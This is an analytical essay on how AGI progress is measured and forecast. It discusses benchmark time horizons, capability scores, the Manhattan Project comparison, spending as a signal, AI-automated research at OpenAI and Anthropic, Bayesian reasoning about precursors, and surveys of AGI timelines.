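Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would not show how close AGI is, because nobody has agreed what horizon an AGI would have. If the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, the horizon has doubled nearly 15 times since 2019, when GPT-2's was about two seconds. The fraction of the necessary doublings this represents depends on the horizon chosen for AGI.

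| Possible finishing line | Doublings still to go | Share of doublings completed |
|---|---|---|
| a working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 81% |
| a working year (2,000 hours) | 7 | 68% |
| a 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 55% |
| no limit | infinitely many | 0% |

The last row is a serious proposal. METR's author thinks there is a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite horizon, because people would not do better than it at any task length. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so on this view growth must eventually speed up, and past doublings do not show when that will happen. The longer targets are also hard to interpret. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or with none, and METR has no tasks that involve working with other people. Unlike Fermi's team, METR has no theory that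 gives it a value to aim for.

ARC has the same difficulty, and the way people design benchmarks adds to it. According to METR's author, most developers choose tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. Easier tasks would be useless from the start, and much harder ones would show no progress for years. Scores on a well-chosen benchmark will therefore start near zero and rise quickly, whether the field is a tenth or nine tenths of the way to AGI. AI that goes from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months on games it has not seen has certainly improved at something difficult, and faster than the games' designers expected, but its score does not measure how much of the work of building AGI is done.

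*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more generally that no measure of AI has a constant unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. A small rise in a score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If this is right, benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but they are a poor guide to whether progress is speeding up.

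### Scores out of a hundred

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a scale on which 100% means AGI, which the other gauges lack. The scale allots ten points to each of ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from people's results on many kinds of mental test.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
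| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029, but the memory storage score would never reach full marks if its own trend continued. The choice to use equal weights also makes a gain from 4 to 10 in mathematics count as much as a gain from 0 to 6 in memory storage, though the second might matter far more to a system that has to hold down a job.

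As in the earlier ten-part example, a system that lacks one ability entirely can score 90% by averaging and zero by multiplying. The formula that Fourati used covers both approaches and everything in between:

score = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

The *s* values are the scores for each of *n* abilities. When *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls towards 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, and below 0 the weakest abilities count even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

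These figures are lower than 27% and 57%, but not obviously more accurate. They depend partly on the tiny number that Fourati substitutes for zeros. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% when that number is a millionth of full marks, but it would be about 31% with a thousandth and about 8% with a billionth. Fourati also imagines a later model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average would be just three points higher, but its geometric mean, calculated the same way, would jump from 16% to about 55%. This modest improvement would do more for the system than everything that separates GPT-5 from GPT-4 if abilities really do multiply, but otherwise the jump is a product of the formula.

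As outside evidence, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. The match did not last, because within months other models were scoring about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 while Hassabis still listed better long-term memory as a missing ability.

In Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, Burnell and colleagues propose measuring ten faculties separately instead of combining them into a single total. These overlap with Hendrycks's abilities but also include attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows). AI systems and a broad sample of adults would take the same tests, and the results would show where the AI falls within the human range for each faculty. A system might do better than 95% of people at reasoning but worse than 90% at learning from experience. Separate results reveal weaknesses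 that an average would hide, and they require no assumption about how the faculties combine. However, the method needs good tests of every faculty, and Google had to launch a public competition to find tests for several of them, including learning and metacognition.

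## How to tell whether a massive project could finish AGI

The Manhattan Project produced a bomb in about three years because physicists already knew which problems to spend the money on. A government may want to know whether AI has reached the same stage, even if nobody can say what share of the work on AGI is done. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call this stage the "runway", when researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries and a hugely funded engineering effort could finish the job within a few years.

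Whether a massive project could finish AGI depends on what Levin and Maas call the problem's surface area. A problem has a large surface area if it divides into known sub-problems that many teams can work on at once. If the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew enough to assign one team to separate uranium and another to work out how to detonate it.

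Suppose AGI is 20 years away at today's level of funding. A share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, because each discovery depends on the one before, and money can make the rest go *N* times faster. The time needed is then

20 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*) years.

| Share of the work that must happen in sequence | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 years | 2.2 years |
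| 50% | 11 years | 10.1 years |
| 90% | 18.2 years | 18 years |

Levin and Maas have in mind a project that takes about three and a half years, like the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, like the Apollo programme. Only the first row fits that timeframe. In the last row, going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up saves about two months.

One discovery can move a field from the bottom row to the top. Levin and Maas worry that governments would then change their behaviour just as suddenly. A government that thought a massive project could finish AGI would expect its rivals to think the same, and might start one before it was sure.

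### Why 2020 looked too early

Levin and Maas thought the runway most likely still lay ahead, because researchers still had basic discoveries to make. They also considered that AI might already be on it, in which case larger versions of existing models would be enough to reach AGI. In their last scenario, there is never a runway, because one cheap discovery suddenly turns existing hardware and software into AGI.

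They thought this last scenario would be surprising, since large engineering efforts had completed all the most comparable projects, such as the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the Large Hadron Collider. This is a weak argument, because a list of megaprojects leaves out anything a small team finished with a good idea, such as the Wrights' aeroplane. The scenario would be more abrupt today than in 2020, because companies now have far more computing power to run such a discovery on.

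Their reasons for thinking that AI was not yet on the runway were better. Almost none of the leading laboratories claimed to have a full plan for AGI. No government seemed to have started a crash programme, and there were no credible rumours of one. No AI laboratory had multibillion-dollar yearly funding, although five technology companies each spent more than ten billion dollars a year on research and development and could have afforded to provide it. Training GPT-3 had cost only an estimated 12 million dollars.

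Levin and Maas proposed six signals that the surface area is growing. The last column of the table applies them to the atomic bomb.

| Signal | What to look for | The bomb around the end of 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| List of sub-problems | solving them all would complete the work | make enough uranium-235 or plutonium, then bring it together quickly |
| Known relation between inputs and results | a given amount of resources buys a predictable amount of progress | physicists could calculate how purer materials would raise *k* |
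| Dependence on capital | equipment matters more than rare discoveries | most of the money was about to go into factories |
| Parallel approaches | one failure will not stop the project | two bomb materials, and several ways to separate uranium |
| Fast feedback | teams can test an idea and correct it quickly | quick for piles, but no test of a bomb until 1945 |
| Behaviour of key actors | people with inside knowledge act as if success is near | leading physicists had stopped publishing on fission |

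### The six signals in late 2026

AI now depends heavily on capital, so it clearly passes the funding test it failed in 2020. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, which describes the prospectus for the company's public share sale, reports that Anthropic spent 7.33 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in 2025, out of 12.65 billion in operating expenses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives 8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier.

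Laboratories also seem to have no trouble finding uses for computing power. Levin and Maas suggested that it would be a sign of a small surface area if scientists could not think how to spend a much larger budget. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power it gave to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers used more on other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. They had plenty of other experiments to run, though we can't tell from this how many lead toward AGI.

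Feedback is fast in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and slower in most other work. Parallel approaches are harder to find. Los Alamos had a second bomb design to develop when the gun-type design failed for plutonium. Several AI companies are competing, but they mostly train similar neural networks in similar ways, so a missing idea could hold them all up.

The criteria AI meets least well are a list of sub-problems and a known relation between inputs and results. Hassabis can name abilities that are missing, but nobody has shown that a system with all of them would be an AGI. Scaling laws relate computing power to a model's loss, not to general intelligence.

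OpenAI and Anthropic have partly avoided this problem by aiming for something narrower, an AI that can do AI research. OpenAI tracks its agents' work using a list of tasks from Epoch AI, which divides such research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing and communicating. Progress on that list is much easier to check than progress on any list for AGI.

### What the spending buys

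At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of US GDP a year. Levin and Maas put the equivalent in 2020 at 80 billion dollars, which they thought was effectively beyond the private sector. US GDP is now a little over 30 trillion dollars, so the same share would be about 125 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expect to make close to 750 billion dollars of AI-related capital investments in 2026. This private spending would be about six times the 125 billion dollar benchmark.

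Most of this money does not pay for AGI research. The Turkish financial site Hisse.net, in *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), counts 496.7 billion dollars of investment by the four companies in nine months. That total covers all their property and equipment, including buildings, power supplies and cooling, and much of it serves cloud customers or runs Meta's social networks. S&P Global (2026) reports that running models for customers should eventually bring in more revenue than training them. Higher prices also account for some of the increase. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reports that Meta raised its budget in April partly because components had become more expensive.

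Anthropic's spending is a closer comparison, because the company does little except develop and sell AI. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was equivalent to about 18 billion dollars a year, roughly a seventh of the benchmark, and that includes the cost of serving customers.

In 2020 the lack of spending was good evidence that investors did not think AGI was close, since there was little else to justify spending so much on AI. High spending now is weaker evidence that they think it is close, because less advanced AI has turned out to be so useful. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Google says customers want more data centres than it can supply. A company with this much demand would build data centres even if it expected AGI to take another fifty years, so outsiders can no longer tell much about AGI from the size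 of the investment.

Promises of future spending may be more informative. Reuters reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists 518 billion dollars of computing and infrastructure obligations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the public version, puts the company's commitments at roughly 800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He says the business plan centres on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. That is close to the behaviour Levin and Maas told people to watch for. But a prospectus is written to sell shares, and other investors are less convinced. The four large technology companies lost 900 billion dollars in market value in one day in October, after reporting how much they were spending. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* nevertheless cites a Bank of America estimate that spending by the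 largest data-centre owners could reach 1,163 billion dollars in 2027.

Some insiders are also asking for the work to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar call. They probably do expect rapid progress, since calling for a slowdown would be an odd way to please investors. Still, Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5, the same month.

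### Projects that start too early

A year before Levin and Maas, two historians and philosophers of science, Martin and Halina, argued against the whole comparison in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They point out that the project began after about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics and needed very little new physics to succeed, whereas nobody has an equivalent understanding of intelligence in animals or machines. The bomb was also a clearly defined problem, and everyone on the project knew after Trinity that they had solved it, but people do not agree on how they would know that they had built AGI.

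Martin and Halina list three other differences between the Manhattan Project and AGI research: the wartime concentration of experts in one place, the scale of the funding, and the fear that Germany would get a bomb first. AGI experts still work for rival companies, but funding is no longer a difference. Martin and Halina estimate the Manhattan Project's total cost at about 30 billion dollars in today's money, and Alphabet invested 51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

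Levin and Maas replied to this essay that the differences need not last. People can also build something before anyone understands it. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists could explain their efficiency, and AI developers also build systems before they understand them. A well-funded project could reach AGI this way without a theory, but if the approach falls short, its developers will not know what to spend money on next.

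Levin and Maas mention one case in which funders misjudged how close they were. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about 100 million dollars a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative. They describe this as a pursuit of what we would now call AGI, by people with a very primitive understanding of what it would require. But the initiative's best-known projects were a driverless vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles, all narrower goals than AGI. The programme also cost less than a hundredth of 0.4% of US GDP a year, so it did not test what a Manhattan-sized effort could do.

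The DARPA project is still a reason to be cautious about these signals. DARPA had a published plan with sub-problems and target dates, and it acted as if success was within reach, so an observer in 1983 might have thought both signals were present. Levin and Maas say that sprints would be worth taking seriously even if nine out of ten were premature. That is sensible advice for a government deciding whether to prepare, but at those odds, any given sprint would still probably fail.

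### AI that does AI research

Levin and Maas noted that hiring twice as many researchers does not produce twice as many discoveries. If AI could do the research, a company could get more of it by buying computing power, so money might speed up some of the work that now depends on a few people's ideas. Evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research comes mainly from the companies developing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show the size of this effect.

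In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its target of building an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, its agents ran for less total time than its researchers worked. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since records began in January 2025, though researchers had much more computing power too.

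eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the point that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs all day and fails adds as much to it as one that succeeds. OpenAI's other figures are more modest. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. As Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observes, OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade.

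In an index published the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. A rise that large probably reflects a real change, but the 26% figure depends on what counts as leading.

Neither company's figures show how much faster research is going overall. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's bottleneck has moved to the people who review the code. This follows from the formula for the 20-year project. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.6 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the job would go less than 1.7 times faster.

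Asking researchers how much AI helps them is not a reliable substitute. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with the tools. Those tools are now old, but people may be no better at judging the new ones. METR (2026) also judged that the evidence in the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Part of that evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

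### What would change researchers' minds

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked what evidence would change their views. Some of the answers can now be compared with later events.

| Milestone | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A time horizon of 40 hours | METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and had too few long tasks to measure more |
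| 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still have to review it |
| AI that makes researchers ten times as productive | companies publish how much they use AI, which does not measure this |
| Good judgement of research ideas in an unfamiliar field | METR's staff found none of the AI tests that models designed useful |
| Companies keeping very advanced models for internal use | OpenAI attributes its proposed Navier–Stokes proof to an unreleased model |

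The researcher who named the 40-hour horizon thought reaching it might take another five doublings of about four months each, which would put it in the spring of 2027. A model that has reached 16 hours is only 1.3 doublings away. Some model may already have passed 40 hours without METR being able to confirm it. Another interviewee foresaw a version of this problem when discussing "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response if AI crosses them. The interviewee said that the more concrete the line is, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about.

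Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder. OpenAI's figures fit this, since its agents write a lot of code but do little planning. If the pattern continues, AI will speed up the parts of research that money could already buy, without much changing the sequence of discoveries.

In one study, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. The company researchers may be right, because they see unpublished results. But they may also be more confident because people who already believe in that path choose to work there, and because companies that depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate. The study cannot settle this because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues did not choose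 them at random.

### Models that outsiders never see

Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected them to release such models. A company that sells access helps its competitors and takes computing power from its own research, but it needs the revenue. Anthropic earned 16.3 billion dollars in the first half of 2026 by selling access to Claude, so stopping would be expensive. It could also sell a weaker model and keep the best one, as several interviewees expected.

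If companies withhold their best models, outsiders will be in much the same position as Flyorov when he noticed the missing physics papers. Even outsiders with some access can fall behind. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's report made claims only about Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR published its review of that report in May, it had already tested an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

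Outside evaluators working inside a company could see new models earlier and check the company's figures on automated research. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to host such evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

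## What follows for estimates of when AGI will arrive

How much people should revise their estimate of when AGI will arrive, based on the AI systems they can already see, depends on how they think progress works. A calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the revision differs between views of progress.

Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether AGI is near or far, and believes progress is gradual. They think there is a 90% chance of visible precursors if AGI is near and a 30% chance if it is far. In 100 imaginary worlds, 50 of each kind, people see precursors in 45 of the near worlds and 15 of the far ones. After seeing precursors, this person should put the chance that AGI is near at 45 out of 60, or 75%. After seeing none, they should put it at 5 out of 40, or 12.5%.

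Someone else believes that nothing useful appears until an AGI is almost finished. On this view, visible precursors are equally likely whether AGI is near or far, so this person's estimate stays at 50% whether or not they see any.

Many people are unsure which view is right. The last column of the table is for someone who gives each view a 50% chance and thinks that, under the threshold view, there is a 10% chance of visible precursors whether AGI is near or far.

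| What people see | Chance AGI is near if progress is gradual | If there is a threshold | For someone undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursors | 75% | 50% | 71% |
| No precursors | 12.5% | 50% | 38% |

The undecided person's confidence in gradual progress also rises from 50% to 86% if they see precursors, and falls to 31% if they see none.

The threshold view therefore supports wide uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, not the belief that it will probably arrive soon. People who compare AGI to the atomic bomb sometimes suggest that it could be close because there would be so little to see beforehand. If someone has lowered their probability that AGI is close from 50% to 12.5% because they see no precursors, this argument should bring them back to 50%. It gives them no reason to go higher, because there would be just as little to see if AGI were far off.

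Commercially useful language models seem to put us in the first row of the table, but this depends heavily on the 30% figure. Even if AGI were fifty years away, we might still have chatbots and coding tools, because companies can profit from them without getting any closer to AGI. If the chance of seeing such products when AGI is far away is 70% instead of 30%, seeing them raises the estimate only from 50% to 56%.

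### A die with twenty sides

If nobody can see any progress, waiting for AGI is like waiting for the twenty-sided die mentioned earlier to show a 1. The chance is the same on every roll, which statisticians call a constant hazard, so the expected wait stays at twenty rolls however many have failed.

With one roll a year, there is an even chance of a 1 within about 14 years. A forecaster who understood the die perfectly would give a median date of 2040 in 2026 and, if no 1 had come up by then, 2050 in 2036. People often make fun of AI researchers for forecasts that recede like this. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of a small set of past predictions, which found that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they make the forecast. That pattern alone does not show that they were reasoning badly.

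The record does suggest that they were too optimistic about the odds. If the chance of AGI had been 5% a year since researchers founded the field of AI in 1956, the chance of getting this far without it would have been less than 3%. Someone who doesn't know how many sides the die has should raise their estimate of the number after each failed roll. If it is equally likely to have 20 sides or 100, the expected wait starts at 60 rolls, and after 20 failures it rises to about 76 more.

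A project with ten known steps, which its team must complete in order, also has an expected wait of 20 years if the team has a 50% chance each year of completing the current step. But that wait falls by two years whenever the team finishes a step. The completion date is also much easier to predict, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 years, against 19.5 for the die. The ten-step project has no chance of finishing within five years, whereas the die has a 23% chance of showing a 1 in that time.

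Vannevar Bush had a nearly complete list of the remaining steps when he forecast the date of the atomic bomb in 1942. AGI forecasters have less to go on, though more than if its arrival were as random as the roll of a die. Researchers can name abilities that AI lacks and see some of them improve, but once AI has them all, they might find that others are still missing.

Wide uncertainty is no reason to put off preparing, since a 23% chance within five years is high for something so important. Sarma and colleagues recommend measures useful on any timeline, such as hiring government staff who can test AI systems. They also warn that premature regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice.

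### Extending a curve

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, assumes that progress is visible and fairly smooth. It has relied mainly on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI can complete. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

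Two of Kokotajlo's changes show how such a forecast works. He shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon he expected an Automated Coder to need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. If a working year is 2,000 hours, it would take 12.3 doublings to get from there to three years and 10.7 to get to one year. With a constant doubling time, the horizon would reach the required length in autumn 2031 under the old assumptions and autumn 2029 under the new ones. The group's dates are earlier, partly because its model allows the growth to speed up.

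The lower requirement, which is a matter of judgement, accounts for six to nine months of that two-year shift. The group has even said that there may be no finite horizon long enough.

For this reason it later added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that these programmers now work twice as fast with AI as without it, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But if AI now makes programmers only 4% faster, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives almost 45 months.

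All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Since the summer of 2026, their forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a pause or strict new laws would make the real dates later.

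Some forecasts are based on computing power rather than visible abilities. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain and when developers could afford it. Her median was around 2050, and Sarma and colleagues report that later analyses with newer data gave dates around 2030. This approach suits people who believe in a threshold, since they can track the growth in computing power even while AI does nothing impressive. However, estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands or more, and matching it might not be enough to produce AGI.

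### Ten steps multiplied together

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a method that gives almost no credit for partial progress. They listed ten things that must all happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied these probabilities.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
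| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| No war derails progress | 70% | 0.5% |
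| No pandemic does | 90% | 0.4% |
| No severe depression does | 95% | 0.4% |

The estimate is so low partly because it is for transformative AGI, defined as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that is in use on a large scale. A superhuman AGI too expensive to replace most workers would not count. If AGI instead means a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, it needs neither robots nor a low price, so it might need only the first two steps, which have a joint probability of 24%.

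They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say the result would be too low if they ignored alternative routes to the same goal, or forgot that each probability should assume success at the earlier steps. They believe they have avoided both mistakes, for example by assuming that a world with AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do now.

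The second mistake, treating steps as independent when they are not, can easily produce a large error. If five steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. If success at the first raises the chance of each of the others to 90%, it is about 33%. An AI that could learn any job faster than a person could presumably help to design robots and chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AGI to speed up progress in robotics, but they doubt that it would do much for chips, whose energy efficiency is already close to physical limits.

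Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lowest probability, 16% for the cost of running an AGI, depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough to match the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for an AGI needing far less computing than a brain, but starting from Carlsmith's figure would still raise this probability considerably.

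The method also gives strange results when there is evidence of progress. If a laboratory demonstrated an AGI tomorrow and it learned faster than people, the first two steps would become certain, but the product would rise only to 1.7%. Anyone who saw such a demonstration would also want to revise the other eight probabilities, and the method provides no way to work out the new values.

### Asking people for a date

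Surveys don't require a shared assumption about how progress works, because each respondent can use their own, but the results are very sensitive to wording. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, one group of AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined estimate was an even chance within 44 years. Another group, chosen at random from the same researchers, estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the corresponding figure was 121 years.

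An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of a similar gap in the 2023 survey to the time employers would need to adopt the machines. That explanation does not work for the 2016 survey, which defined an occupation as automatable if machines *could be built* to do it. The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. The second group first gave dates for four particular occupations, then for one they expected to be automated especially late, and only then for all occupations. People who want their answers to be consistent will put the date for all occupations after the others. Whatever the cause, if the researchers had already had a date for AGI in mind, the two groups' answers should not have been 77 years apart.

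More recent forecasts differ in both their definitions of AGI and their dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, and published their newest dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can make and revise forecasts.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date | When they gave it |
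|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI does better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | spring 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | the same | 2047 | spring 2026 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | one system passes several tests, including conversation, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 | July 2026 |
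| Metaculus, "general AI" | one system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Lifland, AI Futures | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | about 2033 | April 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures | the same | about 2029 | April 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. Without that assumption, the experts would not give AGI an even chance of arriving until some time after 2050. Metaculus has to ask questions whose answers a referee can check, and Sarma and colleagues point out that such narrow targets are easier to reach and so tend to produce earlier dates. Definitions do not explain all of the differences between forecasts, because Kokotajlo is forecasting something at least as hard as the Institute's panel is, and his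 date is about twenty years earlier.

Most of these forecasts have moved earlier. The AI Impacts survey gave 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later, and Metaculus's median was about 2070 in 2020. Some have moved later even while AI was improving quickly. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. Over the same months, the best time horizon rose from around an hour to nearly five hours. Lifland moved his date later because his group had corrected errors in its model and then built a new one, and because METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By April 2026 he had moved it about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's date also went from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025, then moved partway back.

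This is consistent, because a forecast should move when progress differs from what the forecaster expected. Someone who expected even faster progress in 2025 had reason to move their date later. The same reasoning limits what we can learn from the general shift towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues consider one of the more robust signals available. The shift shows that AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected, but not that it will continue to do so. A forecaster who already expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now.

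What people inside AI companies say can also be evidence. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* mentions that some researchers the group respects expect automated AI research even sooner than the group does. If nobody at the companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be at least slight evidence for it. It is only slight evidence because some researchers would probably say so whether or not it was possible. Herbert Simon was an insider when he wrongly predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years.

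### Signs worth watching

Some people list what they would expect to see if AGI were close, rather than giving a date. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, compares a slow scenario with a fast one. It defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In the slow scenario, AI improves mainly at self-contained problems with clear answers, agents disappoint for years, and by 2035 AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone but has not transformed the world. In the fast scenario, AI becomes able to handle messier work and learn continually, and it increasingly improves itself. Even in this scenario, the essay describes AGI before the end of 2028 as hard to imagine without several lucky breakthroughs.

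In the essay, signs of the fast scenario include reasoning models that improve outside mathematics and programming, agents in wide use, data-centre spending that keeps growing geometrically, and about one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models were. The essay forecast major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

Neither scenario has fitted well. Spending has kept growing, and agents have become useful sooner than the slow scenario allowed, at least for programming. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than 2.5 billion dollars a year nine months after its release. But Hassabis still listed continual learning as a missing ability in April 2026, and models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. This falls short of what the essay required for the fast scenario.

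The essay does not give the probability of each sign in each scenario, so it is hard to say how far this should move anyone's estimate. Christiano came closer with the Mathematical Olympiad. He said a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which would double his odds from 1:3 to 2:3. He was therefore treating the medal as twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by then as if it was not.

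People with long lists of signs can also count the same evidence several times. Three independent signs, each three times as likely if AGI is near, would raise a 50% probability that it is near to 96%. But recent progress in mathematics, programming and puzzle games may all come from one improvement, training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. If so, the three successes are only slightly stronger evidence than one of them, which would raise the probability from 50% to 75%.

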